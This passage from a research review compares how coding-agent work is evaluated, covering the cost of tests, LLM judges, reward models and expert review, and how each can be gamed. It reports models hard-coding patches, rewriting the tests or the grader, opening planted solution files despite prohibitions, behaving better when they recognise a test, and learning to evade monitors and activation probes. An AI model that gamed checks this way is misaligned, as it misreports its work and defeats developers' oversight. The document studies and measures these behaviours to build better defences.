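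METR's two comparisons mainly show agents leaving things out rather than gaming the tests. The agents couldn't see the tests in either study, which made it hard to write code just to pass them. In the 2025 study, METR also looked for cheating and discarded several runs in which the agent had found the human fix online. Copied fixes can't explain the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions in the 2026 study, because maintainers would probably accept a copy about as often as the original, which would make the gap smaller.

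Tests can also omit behaviour that the bug report clearly requires. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch to the web framework Django that changed how Django converts special characters for display on a web page. The tests checked the converted text but not the code elsewhere in Django that processes web addresses containing it, so the patch passed without making the necessary change to that code.

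*SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified to estimate how often wrong patches pass. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Stronger tests can also be wrong, and *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because they demanded details specific to the original fix. METR's maintainers rejected a much larger share than 20%, which would make sense if they also cared about things that tests of behaviour can't measure.

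Training against tests can worsen the qualities they leave out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that an optimiser will reduce unmeasured qualities once they compete with measured ones. The code itself shows little sign of this so far. In the 2025 study, patches that passed the tests had about as many documentation and formatting problems as those that failed, although the sample was tiny.

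*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer DeepSeek model with an older one. The newer models fixed more bugs, but on bugs that both models in a pair fixed, automated tools for detecting security and maintenance problems found no consistent difference in quality. These tools would miss many of the faults that a maintainer notices, so the result doesn't rule out a decline in other respects.

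### Do the results apply to current models?

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial because the bugs were old and maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

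The gap also varied by project. After adjustment, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the variation might come from the projects or from how strict the individual reviewers were.

Evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be narrowing. Five models released over little more than a year are too few to establish a trend, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

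More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails one scores zero because the fault is serious enough to stop a merge. One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the other lines directly. The output was correct, but a future change to the function would affect only the first line. This was a blocker under the maintainer's criteria.

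In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The scores give partial credit for quality and include patches that fail ordinary tests, so they don't measure the share of work that maintainers would accept. Code and language models apply the criteria, and no person reviews each patch. The benchmark also has no human baseline like METR's, and the original human fixes might not score 100%. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the original. FrontierCode shows that the best models of late 2026 still often miss standards that maintainers consider important, but it doesn't update METR's figure of 24.2 points.

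Many developers now use coding agents on GitHub, but merge rates there are an imperfect measure of how often people would reject the agents' work, because a merge doesn't always reflect a human judgement. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-written changes on GitHub receive no review, and that other AI agents do much of the reviewing of the rest.

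Results after merging are more encouraging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. Reversal rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The study covers only changes that projects chose to merge, so the rejection rate before merging could still be high. A patch that isn't ready to merge can still save its user time. METR (2026) reported in February that recent models seem to speed developers up, although early-2025 models had slowed experienced ones down.

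### A comparison from mathematics

Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Passing this check is much stronger evidence of correctness than passing a few unit tests. Human reviewers still decide whether a result is general enough, easy to reuse and consistent with the rest of the library.

In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected 15,895 versions of proposed contributions that had passed Mathlib's automated build checks. They counted 4,486 of these as not ready to merge, because the contributors later revised them or the library never accepted them. This 28% isn't a rejection rate, because the researchers chose particular versions from each contribution's history. They also didn't separate AI-written contributions from human ones. Still, reviewers can find a good deal to object to in work that has passed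 a nearly perfect check of correctness.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether AI could do this reviewing. On a sample split evenly between accepted versions and versions that weren't ready, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the accepted versions but identified only 12% of those that weren't ready.

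## What does each kind of evaluation cost?

Expert reviewers find faults that tests miss, but developers can rarely afford to have experts check everything. Besides paying reviewers, developers spend money building an evaluation and time waiting for its results, and they bear the consequences when those results are wrong.

The SymPy repair involves all four costs. Somebody spent time writing the tests and preparing a copy of the project to run them in. Each run uses a little computer time. Training can't use an attempt until its result arrives. And if the patch with three hard-coded numbers passes the tests, developers may train a model to write more patches like it.

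### Prices per verdict

Running existing tests is very cheap. A 16-core machine takes 15 to 30 minutes to check answers to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller, 300-task version of the benchmark, according to SWE-bench's documentation. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists a provider that charged $0.05 per core-hour and $0.01 per gigabyte-hour of memory in September 2026. At those rates, if the 16-core machine has 16 gigabytes of memory, checking each answer costs $0.001 to $0.002.

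LLM judges cost about as much per question, but a rubric may contain many questions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three low-priced language models for the same 5,003 judgements, each applying one criterion to one piece of work. They also tested Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. Many reward models work similarly, so Jev's price is a reasonable guide to the cost of running one.

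Human evaluators cost far more, and how much depends on what they have to read. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowd workers £9 an hour to label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The comments had a median length of 14 words, and each judgement took about ten seconds. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours making 3,069 judgements of AI-written legal work, which the study valued at $48,500 of their time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare finished work such as spreadsheets and presentations. A review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at the occupation's median wage. The reviewers were unusually experienced, so the true cost was probably higher.

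The cost of building an evaluation varies just as widely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry around the start of 2026 and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for one training task with its grader. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data, which is used to train reward models, and calls it a smaller one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics at an average cost of $29.50 each, while a language model wrote them for $0.02 each.

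The price of 1,000 verdicts therefore runs from about a cent to $86,000:

| Evaluator | Building cost | Price of 1,000 verdicts | Time for 1,000 verdicts | Typical costly mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | $200–$2,000 per task (Barber and Denain, around the start of 2026) | $1–$2 (SWE-bench timings at September 2026 rates) | 50–100 minutes on one machine | Accepts faults that no test covers |
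| Reward model | About $500,000 for a smaller data contract (Lambert, 2026) | About $0.01 (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026, for Jev) | 6 seconds | Overrates unfamiliar outputs |
| LLM judge | $0.02–$29.50 per rubric (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, April 2026) | $0.37–$4.11 for one criterion (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) | 3–21 minutes | Repeats other AI judges' errors |
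| Crowd rating | About $96 in wages for a qualification test and a pilot (Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026) | $83 (Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026) | About 3 hours of work | Accepts convincing but wrong answers |
| Expert review | Recruitment and training, with no published price | $15,800 (*JudgmentBench*, May 2026) to $86,000 (Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025) | 79–1,800 hours of work | Depends on which expert does the review |

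Wrong verdicts have no standard price, but in training a false positive can waste computing time as well as reinforce bad work. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. A faulty task bought for $200 could therefore waste 12 times its price on computing.

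### The bill for one training run

Suppose a training run lasts 40 steps, and at each step the policy makes 16 attempts at each of 16 prompts. Judging each attempt once requires 16 × 16 × 40 = 10,240 judgements. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 per human judgement and $0.01 per LLM judgement. At those prices, evaluating the run would cost $51,200 with human judges and about $102 with an LLM judge.

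Some coding experiments, including those in *Sandman* (2026), use runs of 40 steps, but many runs are longer. Zhang's experiment with leaky tests lasted 400 steps. With 256 attempts per step, human judgement for a run of that length would cost $512,000.

The $5 figure is plausible for an ordinary comparison of two answers, since Lambert puts the price of one human preference at $1 to more than $10. But the price of human judgement varies widely. 10,240 verdicts would cost about $850 at the crowd workers' rate for short comments and about $880,000 at the GDPval rate.

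They would also take about 18,600 hours. A team of 20 experts would need nearly three working days to judge the 256 attempts from a single step, and more than five months to judge the whole run. A simple training loop can't start the next step until the judgements arrive, so the computers would be idle for most of that time.

Running ordinary unit tests on all 10,240 attempts would cost less than $20, but a coding agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, for its whole attempt. *Arctic-SWE* calculates that renting 252 sandboxes for one 70-hour training run would cost $1,709 on ordinary cloud servers, or $11,772 from the specialist provider Modal. The researchers avoided nearly all of this expense by using spare capacity on the machines they had already rented for training. Switching to human judges wouldn't remove the sandbox cost, because the agent would still need a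 sandbox to produce the work being judged.

Some programmatic checks are much slower. *CUA-Gym* (2026) provides training tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its checks take about 15 minutes each, partly because they redraw documents before inspecting them. Each verdict costs about $0.05 in machine time, or $540 for the run. Even if all the checks in a step ran at once, they would add ten hours to the run.

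The cost of an LLM judge depends on how much it reads and how many questions it answers. The Qwen team's checklist for judging web pages has about 26 items on average. Judging 10,240 web pages with a separate verdict on each item would cost between $100 and $1,100 at the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid. In *PaperBench* (2025), where AI agents try to reproduce published research, an LLM judge costs about $66 per submission, or about $676,000 for 10,240 submissions. That is far more than human judgement at $5 each, but an expert would charge even more than the LLM judge to grade the same submissions.

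### What experts charge

The cost of expert evaluation depends on the expert's hourly rate and the time spent on each item. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour to check whether 800 requests for legal advice in China contained enough information. This took them 30 hours in total, or $0.56 per request. *JudgmentBench* valued the time of lawyers at two large US firms at $1,000 an hour, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists.

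Some projects pay by the item. The English tutors in *iRULER* (2026) received $70.50 for rating 60 short essays, or just under $1.20 per essay. *ProMedical* (2026) paid experienced physicians $4 per item. At the $100 an hour that *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* assumed for clinicians, $4 would pay for less than two and a half minutes of work. The physicians may have spent longer than that, since wages differ between countries, but a low price can mean that the expert looked less closely.

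Using several human raters multiplies the cost. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that three people would need 35 hours a week to score 100 five-minute conversations, while two AI judges would cost a few dollars a week. This is a rough internal estimate, but the difference is so large that the AI judges would still be cheaper even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

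Expert review can also cancel most of the savings from using AI. In GDPval, GPT-5 produced its work for about 1/474 of what a professional would cost. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if an expert reviewed every piece of work and redid those that weren't good enough, the whole process would be only 1.18 times cheaper than having a professional do everything. With GPT-4o, which beat the professional only 12.5% of the time, it would be more expensive.

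### The hidden costs of cheap checks

If each of the 40 steps uses 16 new tasks, the run needs 640 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost $128,000 to $1.28 million, or $12.50 to $125 per verdict. This comparison overstates the cost of testing, because the price covers both the prompt and the grader, and developers can reuse tasks in later runs. Even so, building the tasks costs far more than running the tests.

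Checking accounts for much of the cost of building a benchmark. For *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, annotators took about 20 minutes to prepare a small task and another 15 to verify it. Tasks covering a whole project took an hour and a half to prepare and an hour to verify. The work took about 1,400 hours at $24 an hour, or roughly $33,600.

Developers also need to validate the tests. *CUA-Gym* runs each check on an unsolved copy of the task and a solved one, which takes 45 minutes and costs about $0.32. This shows that the check distinguishes a reference solution from no solution, but not that it would reject a shortcut. More thorough validation requires people. OpenAI had professional developers screen every task in SWE-bench's test set before it released SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 tasks and still found serious faults in most of them.

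Each SWE-bench task also needs its own isolated sandbox, as Epoch AI explains. Preparing the sandboxes for SWE-bench Verified can take several hours and about 280 gigabytes of storage, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*. Developers must then decide what the agent can access from inside the sandbox. NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%.

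Graders still need repairs after training begins. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for reward hacking. The Qwen team describes repeating this work throughout training, with an AI reviewer regularly examining the policy's recent attempts for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring shortcuts to a monitor that penalises them. Without the monitor, 28.57% of attempts on three versions of SWE-bench passed the tests while using a suspected shortcut, compared with 0.56% with it. The tests were cheap to run, but they needed a second evaluator that had to be updated regularly.

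LLM judges also have the hidden cost of human labels, which developers need to check a judge's verdicts before relying on it. Unell and colleagues' method for choosing which items people should label reduced the number of labels needed by 32.5% and saved $1,041.67 in one medical example.

A judge may also score the same answer differently on different occasions, so developers sometimes pay for several scores and average them. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on questions with one good answer and three worse ones. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the price. A smaller version of the model reached the same accuracy for about a quarter of that higher price when the researchers averaged eight scores and added one sentence telling it what to look for.

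### Human labels bought once and reused

A reward model is expensive to build, but each score then costs much less than a human judgment. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 on 100,000 human comparisons at $5 each, and the reward model trained on them scores 10 million attempts. The comparisons then cost $0.05 per score, and running the model adds almost nothing.

But the labels lose value as the policy changes. They record people's preferences among answers that an earlier model wrote. As training continues, the policy starts producing answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If its scores are useful for only 1 million attempts before the developer needs new labels, the price rises to $0.50 per verdict.

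For this reason, Lambert recommends collecting preferences on outputs from the current family of models. Meta collected preferences for its language model Llama 2 in 14 stages. Under a typical contract, data arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers may have to book people with mathematical or coding skills weeks ahead. Buyers tend to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data never used in a final model.

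Developers can save money by having a language model supply the labels. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) puts human labels at $0.50 to $1.00 each and AI labels at $0.001 to $0.01. Hakimi and colleagues trained small hate-speech classifiers on each kind of label. About 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 cost $28 and produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels costing $316. This advantage disappeared when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 one broad question instead of the two specific questions the crowd workers had answered. They still needed people to label the examples used to test the classifiers.

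### Can an evaluator be cheap, faithful and hard to game?

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team sets out three criteria for evaluators. *Scalability* means that developers can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training. *Faithfulness* is how fully a verdict reflects what the user wants. *Robustness* means that verdicts remain reliable on unusual outputs and as the policy gets better at exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

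According to the team, most evaluators satisfy only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and relatively robust, but cover only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too expensive to scale.

This summary of the trade-offs is useful, but it overrates all of the evaluators. The team's own shortcut figures show that tests can be easy to game without a monitor. LLM judges agree closely with experts on some tasks but not others. In *PRBench* (2025), the best judges agreed with professional experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). But in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges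 usually agreed with medical specialists only about which system was best, and ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so highly that its ratings were negatively correlated with the specialists'.

A judge can also be right on average but unreliable on individual outputs. The Qwen team's LLM judges ranked eight models on building web pages in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. This matters for training, which rewards individual outputs.

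The claim that experts are robust has the least evidence behind it. Experts often disagree. Two GDPval reviewers agreed on 71% of comparisons, and in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two people with advanced training in AI or computer science agreed on only 58% of comparisons between research reports. Weaknesses that many reviewers share make experts easier to game than disagreement alone does, since random errors tend to average out. The Qwen team found that its human evaluators tended to prefer web pages that looked impressive but didn't work, and that a detailed rubric reduced this tendency. The Python programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues also accepted many wrong programs.

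Experts have an advantage because they can investigate something suspicious that nobody thought to put in a test or a rubric. But hardly anyone has trained a model for long against careful expert review, because it costs too much. Expert review may seem robust partly because few models have been trained against it long enough to learn its weaknesses.

### When an extra check pays

An extra check is worth buying when

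r × q × L > c

where q is the chance that a piece of work contains a failure that earlier checks missed, r is the chance that the extra check catches it, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the price of the check.

Most of the numbers in this example come from GDPval. GPT-5's work lost to the professional's about 60% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how serious these losses were, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 1.8% of all GPT-5's work was therefore catastrophic. If an expert review catches 70% of these cases, each review has a 0.7 × 0.018 = 1.26% chance of preventing a catastrophe. An $86 review is then worth buying if a catastrophe costs more than about $6,800. A hospital would presumably buy it, while someone preparing slides for an internal meeting might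 not.

False alarms raise the threshold. If the expert wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable work, and redoing each piece costs $361 (the average in GDPval), this adds about $18 to the cost of each review. A catastrophe would then have to cost more than about $8,200 for expert review to be worthwhile.

A second AI judge is much cheaper but may catch very little. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts on Jev's most confident errors repeated those errors. Suppose a second judge costs $0.10 and catches 4% of the catastrophes that the first one missed. It pays for itself if a catastrophe costs more than about $140, so it is easily worth buying for serious work. But it still misses the other 96%, so the case for paying an expert is almost as strong as before.

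The catch rate, r, is the hardest of these numbers to measure. Developers need to measure it on failures that the earlier checks missed, and these are usually harder to spot than ordinary failures. They also need to remeasure it as training continues, because the policy may learn to produce failures that the extra check misses. If it does, r falls and the check may no longer be worth its price.

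## Which features of a check make it harder to game?

Two checks with the same error rate can lead to very different training runs, because the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

### Random and systematic errors

An error is *random* if it depends on nothing in the answer except whether the answer is right. Suppose a check accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, both at random. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference between them is

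J = 1 − f − m

If f and m are both 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.6. Training still favours right answers, but only about 60% as strongly as it would with an error-free check. If both are 50%, J is zero and the policy learns nothing.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Its score on a standard test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, although J was still 0.4. Slower learning also means a worse final model if the developer can't train for longer.

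A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Suppose a check wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of wrong answers happen to contain it. J starts at 0.99, but once the policy puts the phrase in every answer, all its wrong answers pass and J falls to zero.

Gupta and Joshi describe how Egashira and colleagues planted errors like this in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. The model reached 85.6% accuracy with a normal checker, but ended at 0.6% with one that rewarded the word "python". When the checker rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. LLM judges also have triggers that nobody planted. Some approve an answer that consists of a single colon. One judge tended to approve answers with openings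 that sound like reasoning, and when a policy trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared seven kinds of flawed verifier on one task. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions made under access-control rules, such as why a system blocked an agent from using a tool. Each case has ten features, including the user's role and the target domain. A program can work out exactly which features determined the decision, so the researchers had a true score for every explanation. The model's true score was 0.731 before reinforcement learning, and these were the scores afterwards:

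| Verifier used as the reward | Its flaw | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838–0.905 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.840–0.875 |
| LLM judge | A language model picks out the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Treats similar features as the same | 0.806–0.844 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821, 0.648–0.678 and 0.641 |
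| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.639–0.667 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to cite nearly every feature, because adding features can never make a sufficient set insufficient. One late explanation listed eight features when three had decided the case. The run that ended at a true score of 0.667 had a verifier score of 0.940. With the decision-only verifier, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps, because every attempt in those steps got the decision right and received the same reward.

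The outdated and coarse verifiers did little harm because they still ranked explanations in almost the right order, even when their scores were off. When the noisy verifier randomly misread each of ten features 15% of the time, the model ended below its starting point, about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. But that much noise corrupts about 80% of the scores, which is far harsher than reversing 15% of verdicts. The noisy verifier's own score also ended below the true one, which gave developers a warning.

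Verifiers that overrated the work did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated it, for the same amount of misranking. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, but less (0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally). They could not explain the difference, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

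Developers can look for this kind of flaw before training. They write outputs of known quality, including padded ones, and count how often the verifier ranks the worse of two outputs higher. The sufficiency verifier did so about 21% of the time. This audit doesn't require a policy, but it only finds weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

### Hidden tests, edit alarms and LLM judges

Hiding the tests stops an agent from copying the expected answers into its program, but the agent can still exploit gaps in the tests, as with the hard-coded SymPy patch.

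In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well hidden tests detect reward hacking. They gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten. Each agent could read and edit the remaining cases and the script that ran them. The researchers also automatically flagged changes to the test files and had LLM judges read each final program. People then reviewed the suspicious programs.

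Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were *heuristics*, partial solutions that relied on patterns in the tests, such as printing 0 for every large input. The other four were false alarms, legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every test because the hidden cases had the same gaps as the visible ones.

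The edit alarm was less useful. It went off six times, always for Gemini. In five cases the agent had deleted the test files after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had edited the test script to remove the time limit. The researchers counted this as a hack, although the program it submitted was correct.

LLM judges did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and raised one false alarm, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. The judges did worse on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description, partly because they couldn't see the tests. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases. The reviewers looked at 27 programs in detail and spot-checked the rest, so these figures probably leave out any hack that every method missed. The programs were also short, and Zhong and colleagues found that judges did much worse on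 SWE-bench. None of the agents had trained against these judges.

More tests can close some gaps, but the tests themselves must be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker got a known-wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. When a language model wrote extra tests to stop such patches, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair. Where possible, checking an answer on a second problem with the same structure is more reliable. In one set of logic puzzles, models had learned to list the right label for each example instead of finding the rule behind the labels. A verifier that used equivalent puzzles kept the reward close to the true score.

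### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

Careful tests don't help if the policy's code can change the grader. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task in which the policy could redefine the function that runs the tests. In all ten training runs without a monitor, the policy learned to do this. When they trained the same model with the loophole closed, it ended up far better at programming than models trained with the loophole open and a penalty whenever a monitor detected its use.

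Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which another small model could overwrite its evaluator. The model ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. They also report that securing the graders in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering honest success, so isolating the grader needn't make the task harder.

Leaked answers are harder to remove, because developers have to find them all. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that warning the agent is a poor substitute for removing them. They added a folder to each of 89 programming tasks, containing the solution, the tests and a file explaining the folder's purpose. Software recorded every time an agent opened the solution or test files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended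 shortcuts lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open files with solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks with no warning and 59.8% with the general one, and still did so in 16.3% when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it. Given the same prohibition, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, and its reasoning was that running it wasn't the same as reading it.

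Developers can only name leaks they know about, and they can usually remove those. In practice they would therefore mostly rely on the general warning, and a good deal of hacking continued despite it.

Planted files like these also make good detectors, since every alarm corresponds to a real access. But they can't detect other kinds of hack, and a model may behave better if it recognises the trap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one such task saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

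### A monitor for shortcuts

The Qwen team had already removed later fixes from its projects' histories, and it cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports what one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, did in these environments. An automated reviewer looked for seven suspicious behaviours, and one attempt could include several:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts with it that passed the tests |
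|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Changing the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
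| *All attempts* | | *59.99%* |

Only the attempts that retrieved a solution or looked up the fix did better than average. The team takes this as a sign that its earlier precautions had removed much of the benefit of the other shortcuts. That may be right, but agents probably tamper more often when they are stuck, and those attempts would have a low pass rate even if tampering helped. The table is consistent with both explanations.

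Since an agent can look for answers in ways that no fixed set-up anticipates, the team added the monitor mentioned earlier. It checks the agent's commands, network access and file edits for suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page of the original fix. The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
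|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious pattern ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, suspicious pattern | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Suspicious pattern, passed or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean successes fell sharply, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have kept the worse model. With the monitor, the pass rate was almost eight percentage points lower, but nearly all the passes were clean.

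However, the monitor also determines which successes count as clean. Any hack it misses is counted in the top row as an honest success, and training has taught the policy to avoid the patterns on the monitor's list. Some of the rise from 40.22% to 60.53% could therefore come from shortcuts that aren't on that list. About a third of the clean successes would have to be hidden hacks to cancel the rise completely, assuming the monitor missed none in the other model. That seems unlikely, but only a separate review of the clean successes could show how many are hacks.

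The figures also give no evidence that the monitor made the model better at fixing bugs. Among attempts with no suspicious pattern, about 65% passed without the monitor and 61% with it. The simplest reading is that the model stopped taking the listed shortcuts and solved the tasks where it would have used them about as often as the others.

### Rubrics and observed behaviour

Some goals, such as a good medical answer or an attractive web page, have no tests. Developers often give an LLM judge a rubric of specific questions for these, because it is less likely to make mistakes answering them than giving one overall score.

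A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because it contains the wrong criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on medical answers that shows both. With a weak judge, the policy hadn't met 39% of the criteria it newly got credit for early in training, and this share later rose to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge had fixed the grading, but the policy had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what makes an answer good. Another study found that policies trained with rubrics based on a reference answer scored 35.9 on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one.

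The evidence a judge sees also affects how easily it can be gamed. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained models to build web pages and compared three kinds of judge as the reward. Two were *static*, meaning they assessed fixed evidence such as screenshots and source code. Models trained against them wrote longer and longer styling and scripting code, because the extra code raised their scores.

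The third judge was *interactive*. One model reads the task and the page and plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries these out in a real browser and records what happens, and a judge model scores the recording against a checklist. With this judge as the reward, the pages scored higher on test tasks and the code stayed about the same length, since extra code doesn't make a broken menu open.

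The interactive judge still receives the source code, so a policy could in principle learn to influence the judge through the code. A planner fixes the whole list of test actions in advance, so a policy might also learn to build pages that work only for the actions the planner tends to choose. The team reports no sign of either. It also used the judge to select the best of four attempts as training data, which raised an unfinished model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

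### Policies can learn to fool a monitor

Wong and colleagues had less success with monitors than the Qwen team did. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the task with the replaceable test function, and penalised it whenever a monitor flagged an attempt to hack. They tried an LLM judge and a probe of the model's internal activity as monitors, and with either one, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

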